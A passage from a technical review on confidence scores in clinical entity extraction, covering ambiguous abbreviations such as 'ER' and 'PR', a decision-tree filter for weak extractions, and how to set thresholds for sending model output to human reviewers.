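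Abumelha and colleagues argue that underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence in medicine, where errors can have serious consequences. That is reasonable if those are the only two options, but underconfidence also creates unnecessary review work. With a threshold of 0.90, an underconfident model that scores most features around 0.84 would send most of its output to reviewers, who would find almost nothing to fix.

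Such uniform underconfidence should be easy to correct, since Platt scaling could raise the scores using a modest number of labelled examples. Abumelha and colleagues decided against this kind of correction, partly because it would have used up some of their scarce labelled notes. They also point out that the same word, such as "fever", can be a correct extraction in one exam case and a wrong one in another. Rescaling can't distinguish the two extractions if they have the same score. Their system instead checks each extraction against the note and the feature list for that case.

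## Why do abbreviations with several meanings cause confident errors, and can context expose them?

Abbreviations with several meanings regularly produce correct and wrong extractions with the same raw score, and recalibration can't separate them. For example, a biomarker extractor may score "ER" close to 1 whether the abbreviation means estrogen receptor or emergency room.

Abbreviations make up 30 to 50% of the words in clinical text, compared with less than 1% in general text such as news, according to Liu, Grossman and colleagues (2021) in *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing*. Their database merges eight earlier lists and holds 104,057 abbreviations, of which 23% have more than one meaning and 7% have four or more. "PA" has 142 meanings, including physician assistant, psoriatic arthritis and Pennsylvania.

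Most of those meanings rarely turn up in practice. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* analyses the test data from a 2013 competition. About 81% of the abbreviations marked in that data had a single meaning, or two meanings with the more common one covering over 80% of uses. The other 19% were moderately to highly ambiguous. But a lopsided split is also a problem for confidence scores. If "ER" means the receptor in 95 of 100 training examples, a classifier can be right 95% of the time on "ER" without using the context, and it will be just as confident about the five it gets wrong.

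### Which double meanings produce a wrong label

A token classifier assigns entity types, so an abbreviation with several meanings misleads it only when those meanings belong to different types. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and an extractor of diagnoses is right to mark it in both cases. Any mistake comes later, when other software links "MS" to a disease code, a step the NER score doesn't cover. But "MS" can also stand for morphine sulfate, which is a drug, and labeling it a diagnosis is then wrong.

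The table gives three strings that matter to a biomarker extractor in oncology.

| String | Meaning to extract | Meaning to leave out | Type of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | progesterone receptor | partial response to treatment | two medical meanings |
| MET, met | the MET gene | "met" as in "met with family", or short for metastasis | a medical term and an everyday word |
| ER | estrogen receptor | emergency room | a biomarker and a place |

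The topic of a note can't show which meaning of "PR" is intended, because both belong in a breast cancer record. The model has to use nearby words, such as a staining percentage ("PR 80%") or a course of treatment ("PR after four cycles").

Capital letters would settle most cases of "MET" if doctors used them consistently. Because they don't, *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification* (Sung, Hu and Chen, 2024) included a BERT model that ignores capitals. The problem extends well beyond this gene. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) found 180 medical abbreviations that are also English words, such as "us" for ultrasound and "it" for iliotibial. In 302 short texts that clinicians wrote for the study, such strings appeared 550 times, and only 38 of those were abbreviations. Treating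 every such string as a medical term would be wrong 93% of the time, but ignoring them all would miss the 38 real abbreviations.

A study described below found errors on "ER" with scores of 0.999, even though it should be the easiest of the three abbreviations, since receptors and emergency rooms come up in very different sentences.

### How well software picks the right meaning

Most research on ambiguous abbreviations treats the problem as disambiguation, in which software chooses a meaning from the surrounding text. A token classifier does this implicitly when it labels "ER" as a biomarker or as O, so disambiguation results roughly indicate how much context can help.

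The Clinical Abbreviation Sense Inventory (CASI), a standard English test set, covers 440 common abbreviations and was built from notes dictated at the University of Minnesota's hospitals. Labelling by hand is slow, so larger datasets use reverse substitution. A program finds "progesterone receptor" in a text, replaces it with "PR" and keeps the full term as the answer. *MeDAL* (2020) was made this way from about 14 million medical abstracts. *Token Classification for Disambiguating Medical Abbreviations* (2022) used 2% of it, where abbreviations had 3.35 meanings on average and as many as 18. Some meanings had 14 examples and others over 18,000.

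Rajkomar and colleagues applied reverse substitution to web pages and trained an 80-billion-parameter language model to rewrite clinical text with every abbreviation spelled out. In "This is a 45 yo m pt with chronic lbp who failed pt", the first "pt" means patient and the second means physical therapy, which is easier to work out once "lbp" is recognized as low back pain. Across four test sets, the model found and correctly expanded 92.1 to 97.0% of abbreviations. Of the expansions it attempted, more than 99% were correct for abbreviations with one meaning and 94.4 to 97.1% for those with several, so ambiguity accounted for most of its wrong expansions. It also handled all 38 abbreviations that double as English words correctly.

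Those figures suggest that context is usually enough. Later studies show how much the answer depends on the test:

- **Less context, another language:** Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler (2025), in *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives*, tested 500 excerpts from Austrian hospital notes. Each had about 100 characters of text around one of three acronyms ("AP", "HT" or "VA"). GPT-4 was right 65% of the time, though the same method had reached 98% on part of CASI. Their own method reached 69%, which was not a significant improvement. The language, the acronyms and the amount of context all differ from CASI, so the cause of the drop is unclear.
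- **Small models:** Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *PLACID*, tested language models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. General models found nearly 99% of acronyms but expanded only about 66% correctly. Passing the acronyms on to a medical model raised this to 81%.
- **A new hospital:** Sung and colleagues trained a BERT model on the Minnesota notes, where it was 98% accurate, and ran it on 998 sentences from a neurology department in Taiwan. It got 98% of the "ER"s right, 62% of the "DM"s and none of the "PA"s.

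The correct meaning of "PA" was always among the model's options, but the model never chose it. With five local documents added to the training data, accuracy on "PA" rose to 100%. These percentages may come from few cases (62.07% would fit 18 out of 29), but they suggest that the model had learned to prefer one meaning over another.

Language models show a similar bias toward the more common meaning. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compares two meanings of "PAC" in the LLaMA models. Premature atrial contraction appears an estimated 200 times in the text corpus, and post-anesthesia care 25 times. The smallest model got the common meaning right 72% of the time and the rare one 60%. The largest model did better on both, but still got the common meaning right more often, at 98% compared with 89%.

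Average accuracy can hide this weakness. Aithal and colleagues call an example "overshadowed" if the correct meaning is not the abbreviation's most frequent one in the dataset. Only 613 of their 6,299 test texts were overshadowed, so a lookup table that always gave the most frequent meaning would score about 90% while getting every overshadowed case wrong. Their combination of general and medical models scored 81%. The comparison favors the lookup table because it uses frequencies from the test data, but it shows why a hospital should measure accuracy on the rarer meanings separately.

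### Cases the sentence can't resolve

Some abbreviations stay ambiguous however well a model uses the sentence. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) describes a patient who was thought to have cerebral palsy for four years because someone had written "CP" to mean cleft palate. No model could recover that meaning from a line like "history of CP". The patient's earlier notes might have settled it quickly, but BERT models read at most 512 word pieces at a time, and an extractor normally processes one document without seeing the others.

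If half of the patients with "history of CP" in similar notes have cerebral palsy, a calibrated score for that meaning would be 0.5, and the extraction should go to someone who can open the chart.

Information about the note can sometimes replace a search of the chart. *ACE-ICD* (2025) lists note metadata among the sources that earlier disambiguation work used. For example, "CP" is more likely to mean cleft palate in a note from a craniofacial clinic. The hospital can matter too. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" stood for Alcoholics Anonymous on one Florida hospital's approved list and for acute appendectomy on an Idaho hospital's list.

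A model given more of the record can still answer incorrectly. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry*, had language models answer registry questions from unprocessed patient records. Two human abstractors had sorted the questions into six categories, from simple medication flags to the timing of events. The models' accuracy fell steadily as the questions became more ambiguous and needed more clinical reasoning, and it was far below that of human abstractors even when the software restricted each question to particular documents. The questions were not about abbreviations, so this is only indirect evidence about "CP" or "PR".

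A few abbreviations may make sense only to the person who wrote them. Harshe and colleagues asked doctors and nurses for unfamiliar acronyms from real notes and listed the meanings of two, "AVCOOBTC" and "WOALS", as unknown.

### How "admitted to ER" gets a score of 0.999

The emergency room example comes from Jiwani and colleagues, who work for ConcertAI, a company that extracts data from oncology records. They compared two invented sentences:

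- "Patient is treated for ER positive breast carcinoma"
- "Patient reported severe chest pain admitted to ER"

Their BERT biomarker model gave "ER" a probability of 1.000 for the B-biomarker label in the first sentence and 0.999 in the second. Both sentences contain all the context a person needs to tell what "ER" means.

Imbalanced training data is probably part of the explanation. If "ER" means the receptor in 98 of every 100 training examples, the odds start at 49 to 1 in favour of the receptor. Even an ideal classifier would need surrounding words that are 49 times as common with the emergency-room meaning as with the receptor meaning to make the two equally likely. "Admitted to" should easily be that distinctive, but the network has only two examples in every hundred from which to learn this.

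Jiwani and colleagues also plotted the network's final-layer vectors in two dimensions. The emergency-room "ER" lies in a sparse area at the edge of the cluster of real biomarkers. So the context did change the vector, but not enough to move it across the boundary between labels. The softmax then turned this borderline location into a near-certain score. Pearce and colleagues found similar feature overlap in image classifiers.

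### Using the scores of neighbouring words

The two sentences do differ in the probabilities of the other words. In the receptor sentence, the I-biomarker probability is 0.048 for "positive", 0.003 for "breast" and 0.002 for "carcinoma". In the emergency-room sentence, the biomarker probability of every word except "ER" rounds to 0.000. Words that often appear next to biomarkers in the training data get a small biomarker probability, though the classifier still correctly labels them O. Jiwani and colleagues call this effect "semantic pull".

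They turn the pattern into numbers with a probability density map. For each label, the map has ten bins, covering probabilities from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Each neighbouring word piece adds its probability for that label to the matching bin, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

map(b, k) = (1/N) Σ_t w_t × p_t(k), where w_t = exp(−d_t² / 2R²)

Here b is the bin, k is the label, N is the number of pieces in the text and d_t is the distance from piece t to the extraction. The sum covers the pieces, other than the extracted one, whose probability for label k falls in bin b. R sets how quickly the weights shrink. With the labels B, I and O, the map has 30 entries.

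The published values for the two sentences match R = 1, which gives weights of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011 at distances of one, two and three pieces. For the receptor sentence, the entry for I-biomarker in the lowest bin is therefore

(0.607 × 0.048 + 0.135 × 0.003 + 0.011 × 0.002) / 8 = 0.004

and almost all of it comes from the word "positive". In the emergency-room sentence the same entry is 0.

The useful signal in this example is the 0.004. The entry for O in the top bin also differs, at 0.185 for the receptor sentence and 0.094 for the emergency-room sentence, but this has little to do with meaning. "ER" comes last in the emergency-room sentence, so it has neighbours on only one side. If the sentence were "Admitted to ER with severe chest pain" and the neighbours still had O probabilities of 1, the entry would be 0.21, higher than in the receptor sentence.

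R = 1 may apply only to the illustration. With R = 1, the weights can't add up to more than about 1.5, but in an example from the trained system, the cutoffs for the top O entry are around 7. The trained system must therefore use a wider window or a different scale.

Jiwani and colleagues add ordinary statistics to the map, including the mean and maximum probability, the entropy, the relative spread of the scores, and the difference and ratio between the best and second-best labels. They compute such statistics for the extracted piece, the whole word, the phrase, the neighbouring pieces and the surrounding text.

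These numbers go into a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this entry above 0.5?", and then classifies the extraction as strong or weak. The tree learned from a large set of extractions that clinical experts had marked as true or false. The system deletes the weak extractions. The NER model does not change, and the extra step adds little computing time.

### What the tree achieved

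The company's own data came from 50,000 patients treated for lung or breast cancer in 2024. The labelled set for biomarkers had 6,700 true entities and 24,500 false ones, which experts chose because they looked like biomarkers. Jiwani and colleagues compared the tree with three standard methods: a softmax threshold, temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the F1 score of the NER model alone, then how much each method raised or lowered it.

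| Entity | F1 of NER model alone | Decision tree | Softmax threshold | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 0.933 | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| Surgery | 0.927 | +0.015 | −0.023 | −0.038 | −0.024 |
| Drug names | 0.895 | +0.037 | +0.011 | +0.018 | +0.024 |
| Tumour grade | 0.914 | +0.011 | −0.005 | −0.014 | −0.009 |
| Tumours | 0.877 | +0.029 | +0.003 | +0.005 | +0.002 |
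| Histology | 0.932 | +0.003 | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

The tree was best for five of the six entity types. The exception was histology, the microscopic type of the tumour, where the tree barely improved on the NER model and all three standard methods did better. For biomarkers, the tree's F1 corresponds to about 10 errors (false positives plus missed entities) for every 100 correct extractions, down from about 14.

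Jiwani and colleagues also ran the models, without further training, on MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymized hospital records. Because experts labelled only some of the entities in a random sample, the team could not calculate F1. They instead report the share of true entities and the share of false positives that each method removed, shown in that order in each cell below.

| Entity | True and false entities in sample | Softmax threshold | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Decision tree |
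|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 200 and 150 | 6%, 0% | 6%, 1% | 6%, 2% | 6%, 88% |
| Surgery | 950 and 100 | 1%, 32% | 1%, 42% | 3%, 68% | 2%, 55% |
| Drug names | 5,600 and 1,000 | 2%, 24% | 2%, 31% | 5%, 44% | 1%, 47% |
| Tumours | 500 and 100 | 0%, 41% | 1%, 77% | 1%, 77% | 2%, 87% |

For biomarkers, a score threshold strict enough to discard 6% of the true ones removed none of the false ones, so the false ones were not among the lowest-scoring extractions. No correction that preserves the ranking of the scores could have fixed this. The tree removed 88% of the false biomarkers while losing the same share of true ones.

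The standard methods were much more competitive on the other entities. On tumours, temperature scaling removed 77% of the false positives and lost 1% of the true entities, while the tree removed 87% and lost 2%. On surgery, Monte Carlo dropout removed 68% of the false positives and the tree removed 55%, but dropout also lost more true entities. The scores seem to fail completely only for biomarkers. Lookalike abbreviations such as "ER" are a plausible reason, but Jiwani and colleagues don't break the errors down by word.

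### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison is tilted towards the tree, which learned from thousands of expert-labelled errors, while the standard methods had only a cutoff or a temperature to adjust. Some of the tree's advantage may come from those labels instead of the density map. A fairer test would give the same labels to a simpler model, such as one that uses only the extracted word and its score. The labelled errors could also be used to retrain the NER model. Jiwani and colleagues say retraining brings diminishing returns after a certain point, but they give no figures. They also don't test the tree without the density map, so the map's contribution is unknown.

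Jiwani and colleagues don't describe the mix of examples behind their F1 scores. It must differ from the mix of 24,500 false and 6,700 true biomarkers, because if the NER model had extracted all of those, its precision would have been 21% and its F1 at most 0.35, not 0.933. They also don't explain how they kept the tree's training examples out of the test.

The standard methods also did worse than they should have on some entities. On surgery, all three scored below the unfiltered NER model's F1 of 0.927, which a threshold of zero would have matched by removing nothing. The settings Jiwani and colleagues chose as the best therefore did not give the highest F1 on this test.

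The MIMIC-III biomarker sample has only 150 false entities. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the tree's 88% would run from about 82 to 92%, still far above 2%. But a large share of them may be the same few strings, such as "ER" in admission notes, in which case the result mainly shows that the tree can handle those strings. All three authors work for the company that built the system, and no outside group took part in the study.

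Their second example, an invented report, raises a further difficulty. The text reads "RLL primary met to the brain, PDL1 50% and positive ALK", and the NER model confidently labels "met" as a biomarker, although here it refers to metastasis. PD-L1 and ALK are real biomarkers, so if biomarker-like neighbours indicated a true extraction, "met" should have looked strong. The tree correctly classified it as weak, but must have done so for some other reason.

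The published decision path has nine conditions. The first requires some high-probability biomarker among the neighbours, which PD-L1 or ALK would satisfy. Others require the word before "met" to have a confident label, and the third most likely label for "met" to be less than about two-thirds as probable as the second. Jiwani and colleagues describe this as replicating human reasoning. That seems to overstate the resemblance, because a person would rely on "to the brain", and no condition refers to what those words mean. The conditions are easy to read but don't explain why "met" is not a gene here.

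The neighbour signal could also fail in the opposite direction. In "HER2 positive breast cancer, seen in ER overnight", "ER" means the emergency room but appears near cancer terms and a real biomarker. In "ER status: see outside report", it means the receptor but has almost no supportive context. "PR" is likely to be harder still, since a partial response is often mentioned in the same sentence as a tumour and its biomarkers. Jiwani and colleagues report no results for sentences like these, which would be the best test of whether the map captures meaning or just the presence of other oncology words.

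A disambiguation model would check an abbreviation's meaning more directly. Sung and colleagues' model pairs the sentence with each possible meaning and scores each pair. A hospital could run such a model on each extracted abbreviation and flag any "biomarker" for which "emergency room" scored highest. However, the model can only choose the correct meaning if it is on the list. Kugic and colleagues' method could resolve "HT" to the German for "heart sound" but not to hydroxytryptamine (serotonin), which was missing from their list. A disambiguation model can also be strongly biased toward particular meanings, as the "PA" result showed.

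### Deleting weak extractions or sending them to a reviewer

Jiwani and colleagues' system deletes every weak extraction without human review. The effect is clearest for the MIMIC-III biomarkers. The table compares deletion with deferral for that sample, assuming that it consists of 350 extractions from the NER model, 200 true and 150 false, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| | Delete weak extractions | Send weak extractions to a reviewer |
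|---|---|---|
| Extractions to check | 0 | 144 |
| False biomarkers removed | 132 | 132 |
| True biomarkers lost | 12 | 0 |
| False biomarkers left | 18 | 18 |

Deferral would recover the 12 true biomarkers, but the reviewer would need 12 checks to find each one. It would not catch the 18 false ones that the tree classifies as strong, which make up 9% of the extractions that go through without review. If the hospital instead used the softmax threshold to choose what to review, the reviewer would check 12 extractions that were all correct, and 44% of the rest would be wrong.

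Whether 12 checks per recovered biomarker are worthwhile depends on how the data will be used. Deletion is probably fine for a rough count of how many patients had a receptor test, since most results appear in several notes. In trial recruitment, however, one of the 12 might be the only mention of a patient's positive result, and deleting it would turn a correct extraction into a missed entity.

Deletion also makes the loss hard to monitor. The 6% figure comes from one labelled sample, and the rate could rise if doctors changed how they write their notes. With deferral, reviewers' decisions show which of the extractions the tree called weak are true entities, so the hospital would have a running count of them. If the system deleted those extractions instead, someone would have to sample and check them to get the same information.

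The hospital could handle weak extractions differently depending on how likely they are to be false. A decision tree sorts them into groups, and the hospital can calculate from the training data what share of each group was false. If 995 of 1,000 cases in a group were false, reviewing them all would recover only five true entities, so deletion may be reasonable. If 600 of 1,000 were false, deletion would discard 400 true entities. Jiwani and colleagues report only two labels, strong and weak, but the same tree could produce a graded score.

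## Where should the threshold for human review be set?

In selective prediction, software accepts the extractions that score at or above a threshold and defers the rest to human review. The threshold determines coverage, the share of extractions accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted.

The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 extractions, 80 of them wrong, from a model with calibrated scores. The last column gives the total cost of reviews and accepted errors, assuming one error costs as much as 50 reviews.

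| Threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Reviews | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 28 | 3.1% | 100 | 1,500 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 10 | 1.3% | 250 | 750 |
| 0.98 | 60% | 5 | 0.8% | 400 | 650 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | 700 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. If the scores rank errors below correct extractions, risk falls steadily as coverage falls, but real curves can be less regular. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) plots them for three methods of classifying clinical text with the same language model. With the best method, risk rose smoothly from 0 at low coverage to 0.21 at full coverage. With another, risk swung between 0.14 and 0.49 over the lower half of the coverage range,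 so a stricter threshold could leave a higher error rate among the accepted cases.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a review costs C_r, an accepted error costs C_e, and the reviewer is always right. If an extraction has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × C_e on average. Reviewing it costs C_r whether it is right or wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_e < C_r, which means p > 1 − C_r / C_e

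If avoiding one error is worth 50 reviews, the confidence threshold for review is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. If it is worth ten, the threshold is 0.90. This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. If reviewers miss some errors, review is less valuable and the threshold is lower.

In the invented table, total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.98, as the rule predicts. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 150 reviews and catches five more errors. That is 30 reviews per error, which is worthwhile because an error costs as much as 50 reviews. Raising it to 0.99 adds another 200 reviews but catches only three more errors, or about 67 reviews per error, which is above that limit.

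The 2% error probability applies to an extraction right at the threshold. Most accepted extractions score higher, so the selective risk at a threshold of 0.98 is 0.8% in the table. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a threshold on a calibrated score as a lower bound on the expected accuracy of what the system accepts.

A similar calculation applies to deleting extractions, as Jiwani and colleagues' system did with weak ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes systems that use two thresholds to accept the top group, reject the bottom group and send only the middle group to a reviewer. If C_m is the loss from deleting a correct extraction, deletion has a lower expected loss than review when p, the probability that the extraction is correct, is less than C_r /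 C_m. In the earlier example of weak extractions, deletion has the lower expected loss for the group with five true entities per 1,000 if C_m is less than 200 times C_r, and for the group with 400 if C_m is less than 2.5 times C_r.

### Why the cost rule needs calibrated scores

The cost rule compares p with a fixed number, so it fails if a score of 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance of being right. With classifier B, from the earlier calibration example, a threshold of 0.98 accepts both errors, which together cost as much as 100 reviews. The hospital could find the better threshold of 0.985 only by checking labelled examples.

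Calibration affects the decision only around the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. When the threshold is very high, however, small errors in the estimate matter. If a hospital labels 200 extractions that score around 0.98 and 98% are right, the margin of error is about two percentage points, as large as the error rate itself.

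A hospital can also set a goal that doesn't require a cost estimate, such as the highest coverage with selective risk under 1%, or the lowest risk with at least 70% coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these goals and the cost-based one all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose probability of error is below some cutoff. If the hospital uses labelled data to set the cutoff, the scores only have to rank the cases correctly. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) similarly recommends choosing the threshold from measured error rates instead of applying Chow's rule directly to estimated scores.

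Alves and Vermeersch found that a better-calibrated confidence score can be less useful for filtering out wrong answers. They tested confidence scores on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's ratings of its own answers had an ECE of 0.07 but took just eight distinct values. A cutoff of 0.5 accepted almost every answer, and 18% of the accepted answers were wrong. A classifier trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE of 0.22, but the same cutoff accepted 76% of the correct answers, and only 5% of the accepted answers were wrong.

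### When reviewers can read only so many cases a day

Suppose the 1,000 extractions in the invented table arrive in one day and reviewers can check only 250. The cost rule would send 400 to review, so the best available option is to review the 250 with the lowest scores. That puts the threshold at 0.95 and selective risk at 1.3%. If 2,000 similar extractions arrive the next day, 250 reviews cover only those scoring below about 0.80 and a few just above it. Selective risk roughly doubles, although the model and the type of notes are the same.

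Reviewers' capacity has to be measured over the period in which they work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases per batch, such as one day's cases, because a workload that balances over a month can still be unmanageable on particular days. A threshold chosen from last month's scores may also send reviewers a different number of cases this month. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), on biomedical question answering, attributes such differences to changes in the distribution of scores and to ties near the cutoff.

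If cases can wait for review, the threshold should depend on the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace C_r in the cost rule with the full cost of deferring one more case, including the delay it causes for later cases. If an error costs 50 times as much as an ordinary review, but a backlog makes the next review five times as costly as usual, the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.90. When the queue is full, their system accepts every prediction without review.

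Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with learning from reviewers' decisions. Only deferred cases are reviewed, so a system that wrongly treats a score level as reliable will accept those cases and get no feedback to correct the error. Their method assumes low accuracy at each score level until enough cases have been reviewed. A hospital with a fixed threshold could instead check a random sample of accepted extractions.

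Sometimes no threshold meets every requirement. If a hospital wants selective risk below 1% and can review at most 30% of extractions, no threshold in the invented table meets both limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that such a system should run only with full review. It also proposes choosing the threshold on one set of labelled data, testing it on another, and not relaxing it after seeing the test errors. These precautions matter because a threshold that looks best on a small sample may do so partly by chance. Thresholds with statistical guarantees address this problem.

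### One threshold for each entity type

How serious an error is depends on what the software extracted. If a wrong HER2 result is as bad as 200 extra reviews and a wrong body part is as bad as five, the cost rule gives thresholds of 0.995 for HER2 results and 0.80 for body parts. A single threshold would either accept too many doubtful HER2 results or send many body-part extractions to reviewers.

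Calibration can also differ between entity types. Predictions scored 0.95 might be correct 95% of the time for drug names and 70% of the time for biomarkers. One remedy is to calibrate each type separately and then use a single threshold, which works if errors are equally serious for every type. The other is to keep the raw scores and set a threshold for each type. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits this idea to Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

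Separate thresholds need more labelled data, because each one is set using only examples of its own type. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, compared them with a single threshold on fields, such as prices, that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts. The aim was to accept as many fields as possible with at most 10% errors. With a simple confidence score, a single threshold accepted 4% of fields, and separate thresholds for each field type accepted about 13%.

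A single threshold accepted 33% with a more flexible score that used the field type as an input. When Gurram removed the type from that score and set a separate threshold for each type, coverage fell to 25%. For clinical extraction, this suggests giving the entity type to the model that computes the corrected score, where possible. Separate thresholds make more sense when the score is fixed or too simple to use the type. However, receipts are very different from clinical notes. Entity types whose errors differ in seriousness would also still need different thresholds.

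### Entity, sentence, report or patient

Software can defer a single entity, the sentence around it, the whole report or a patient's entire record. Larger units give the reviewer more context, but they are more likely to contain an uncertain prediction.

*RadGraph* (Jain and Agrawal, 2021) describes a public dataset of chest X-ray reports with a test set of 100 reports labelled by radiologists. Those reports contain 2,766 entities, or about 28 each, according to the counts in *RadLing* (2023). Suppose that each entity has a 95% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, and that the software accepts a sentence, report or patient record only if every entity in it passes. It would then accept 77% of sentences with five entities, 24% of reports with 28, and almost no patient records with ten such reports.

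The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per entity or per report. If 1% of accepted entities are wrong and errors are independent, about 25% of reports with 28 accepted entities contain at least one error. In practice, errors cluster, so for the same error rate per entity, fewer reports contain an error than if errors were independent, but those that do tend to contain several. Gurram found that clustering roughly halved the effective number of examples on receipts and two other kinds of document.

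A reviewer who checks one highlighted entity can work quickly but may not notice an entity that the software missed elsewhere in the report. Reading the whole report gives the reviewer a chance to find it but means rechecking many correct extractions. At the patient level, scoring a conclusion, such as HER2 status, makes more sense than requiring every mention to pass, because one doubtful mention matters less if five independent notes agree on the result.

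Review time also depends on whether the reviewer already has the report open. Suppose that finding and reading a report takes 60 seconds, checking each extraction takes another 5, and an error is weighted as equivalent to 3,250 seconds of review. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 0.98 for the first deferred extraction in a report, which takes 65 seconds to review, and 0.998 for the others, which take only 5 seconds each. A system that scores entities one at a time could therefore defer extractions that score below 0.98 and, once the reviewer has opened a report, also show the others in it that score below 0.998.

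### RadAnnotate: thresholds for chest X-ray reports

*RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) combines per-type thresholds with deferral of larger units. It is meant to reduce the time radiologists spend labelling text for datasets like RadGraph. The system extracts four types of entity: anatomy, such as "lungs", and observations that are present, absent or uncertain. The doctor's hedging is therefore part of the entity type, so "possible edema" is labelled as an uncertain observation.

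Shetty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, for each entity type. They split RadGraph's 425 training reports into 2,425 sentences and trained each model to list the entities of its type or return an empty list. On the 511 test sentences, F1 was 0.91 for anatomy, 0.83 for present observations, 0.93 for absent ones and 0.62 for uncertain ones. Only 309 training sentences contained an uncertain observation, while 2,033 contained an anatomy entity. In a separate experiment with 50 labelled examples, adding synthetic ones raised F1 for uncertain observations from 0.61 to about 0.70, but the models used for routing were trained only on real reports.

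Each entity's confidence score comes from a single logit, though Shetty and colleagues don't explain how a model that generates text produces one per entity. They set the thresholds on 256 of the test sentences, trying every value from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they calculated a match score:

match score = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct extractions, FP the number of incorrect extractions and FN the number of missed entities. For each type, they recorded the lowest threshold that reached each of four target scores.

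| Entity type | Target 0.80 | Target 0.85 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | not reached |
| Observation present | 0.36 | 0.91 | not reached | not reached |
| Observation absent | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Observation uncertain | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |

A single threshold of 0.91 would have been stricter than necessary for anatomy at the 0.90 target and too lenient for absent observations. Raising the threshold also reduced coverage more for present observations than for absent ones. For present observations, raising it from 0.36 to 0.91 increased precision from 0.927 to 0.978 but cut coverage from 99% to 65%. For absent observations, raising it from 0.00 to 0.95 increased precision from 0.899 to 0.929 and cut coverage only from 100% to 89%.

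Shetty and colleagues then applied the thresholds to the other 255 items. They used the best available threshold for each entity type that had missed its target. The software accepted an item if at least 95% of its extracted entities passed their thresholds.

| Target | Accepted | Sent to review | Match score, accepted | Match score, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 228 | 27 | 0.867 | 0.706 |
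| 0.85 | 160 | 95 | 0.897 | 0.769 |
| 0.90 | 140 | 115 | 0.919 | 0.772 |
| 0.95 | 137 | 118 | 0.919 | 0.775 |

The scores separated harder items from easier ones. In the third row, the reviewed items make up 45% of the total but account for about 70% of the shortfall from perfect match scores, if those scores are averages over items. Accepting even fewer items brought no further improvement, and no setting reached 0.95.

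Isotonic calibration brought the scores closer to the true accuracy. ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.034 for present observations and from 0.347 to 0.200 for uncertain ones. At the 0.80 target, with a slightly looser rule that required 90% of entities to pass, the match score of accepted items rose from 0.865 to 0.890, but the software accepted 20% fewer items. Moving the uncalibrated system to its 0.85 target gave a similar trade-off, with 30% fewer items accepted and a match score of 0.895. This similarity is expected because isotonic calibration can't reverse the order of two extractions.

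### Do the results support the claimed time saving?

Shetty and colleagues report that accepting 140 of 255 reports without review cuts annotation time from 510 to 230 minutes, at two minutes per report. But the 255 items appear to be sentences, because RadGraph's test set has only 100 reports, split into 511 sentences, and 255 is half of that. Labelling all 100 reports at two minutes each would take 200 minutes, so labelling half the sentences should take about 100 minutes, not 510.

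Requiring 90% of entities to pass instead of 95% changed the number of accepted items by exactly one in every row. With about five entities per sentence, a single failure leaves 80% passing, so both rules nearly always require every entity to pass. A report with 28 entities could have one failure under either rule, but two only under the 90% rule, so the results would probably have differed more for reports of that length.

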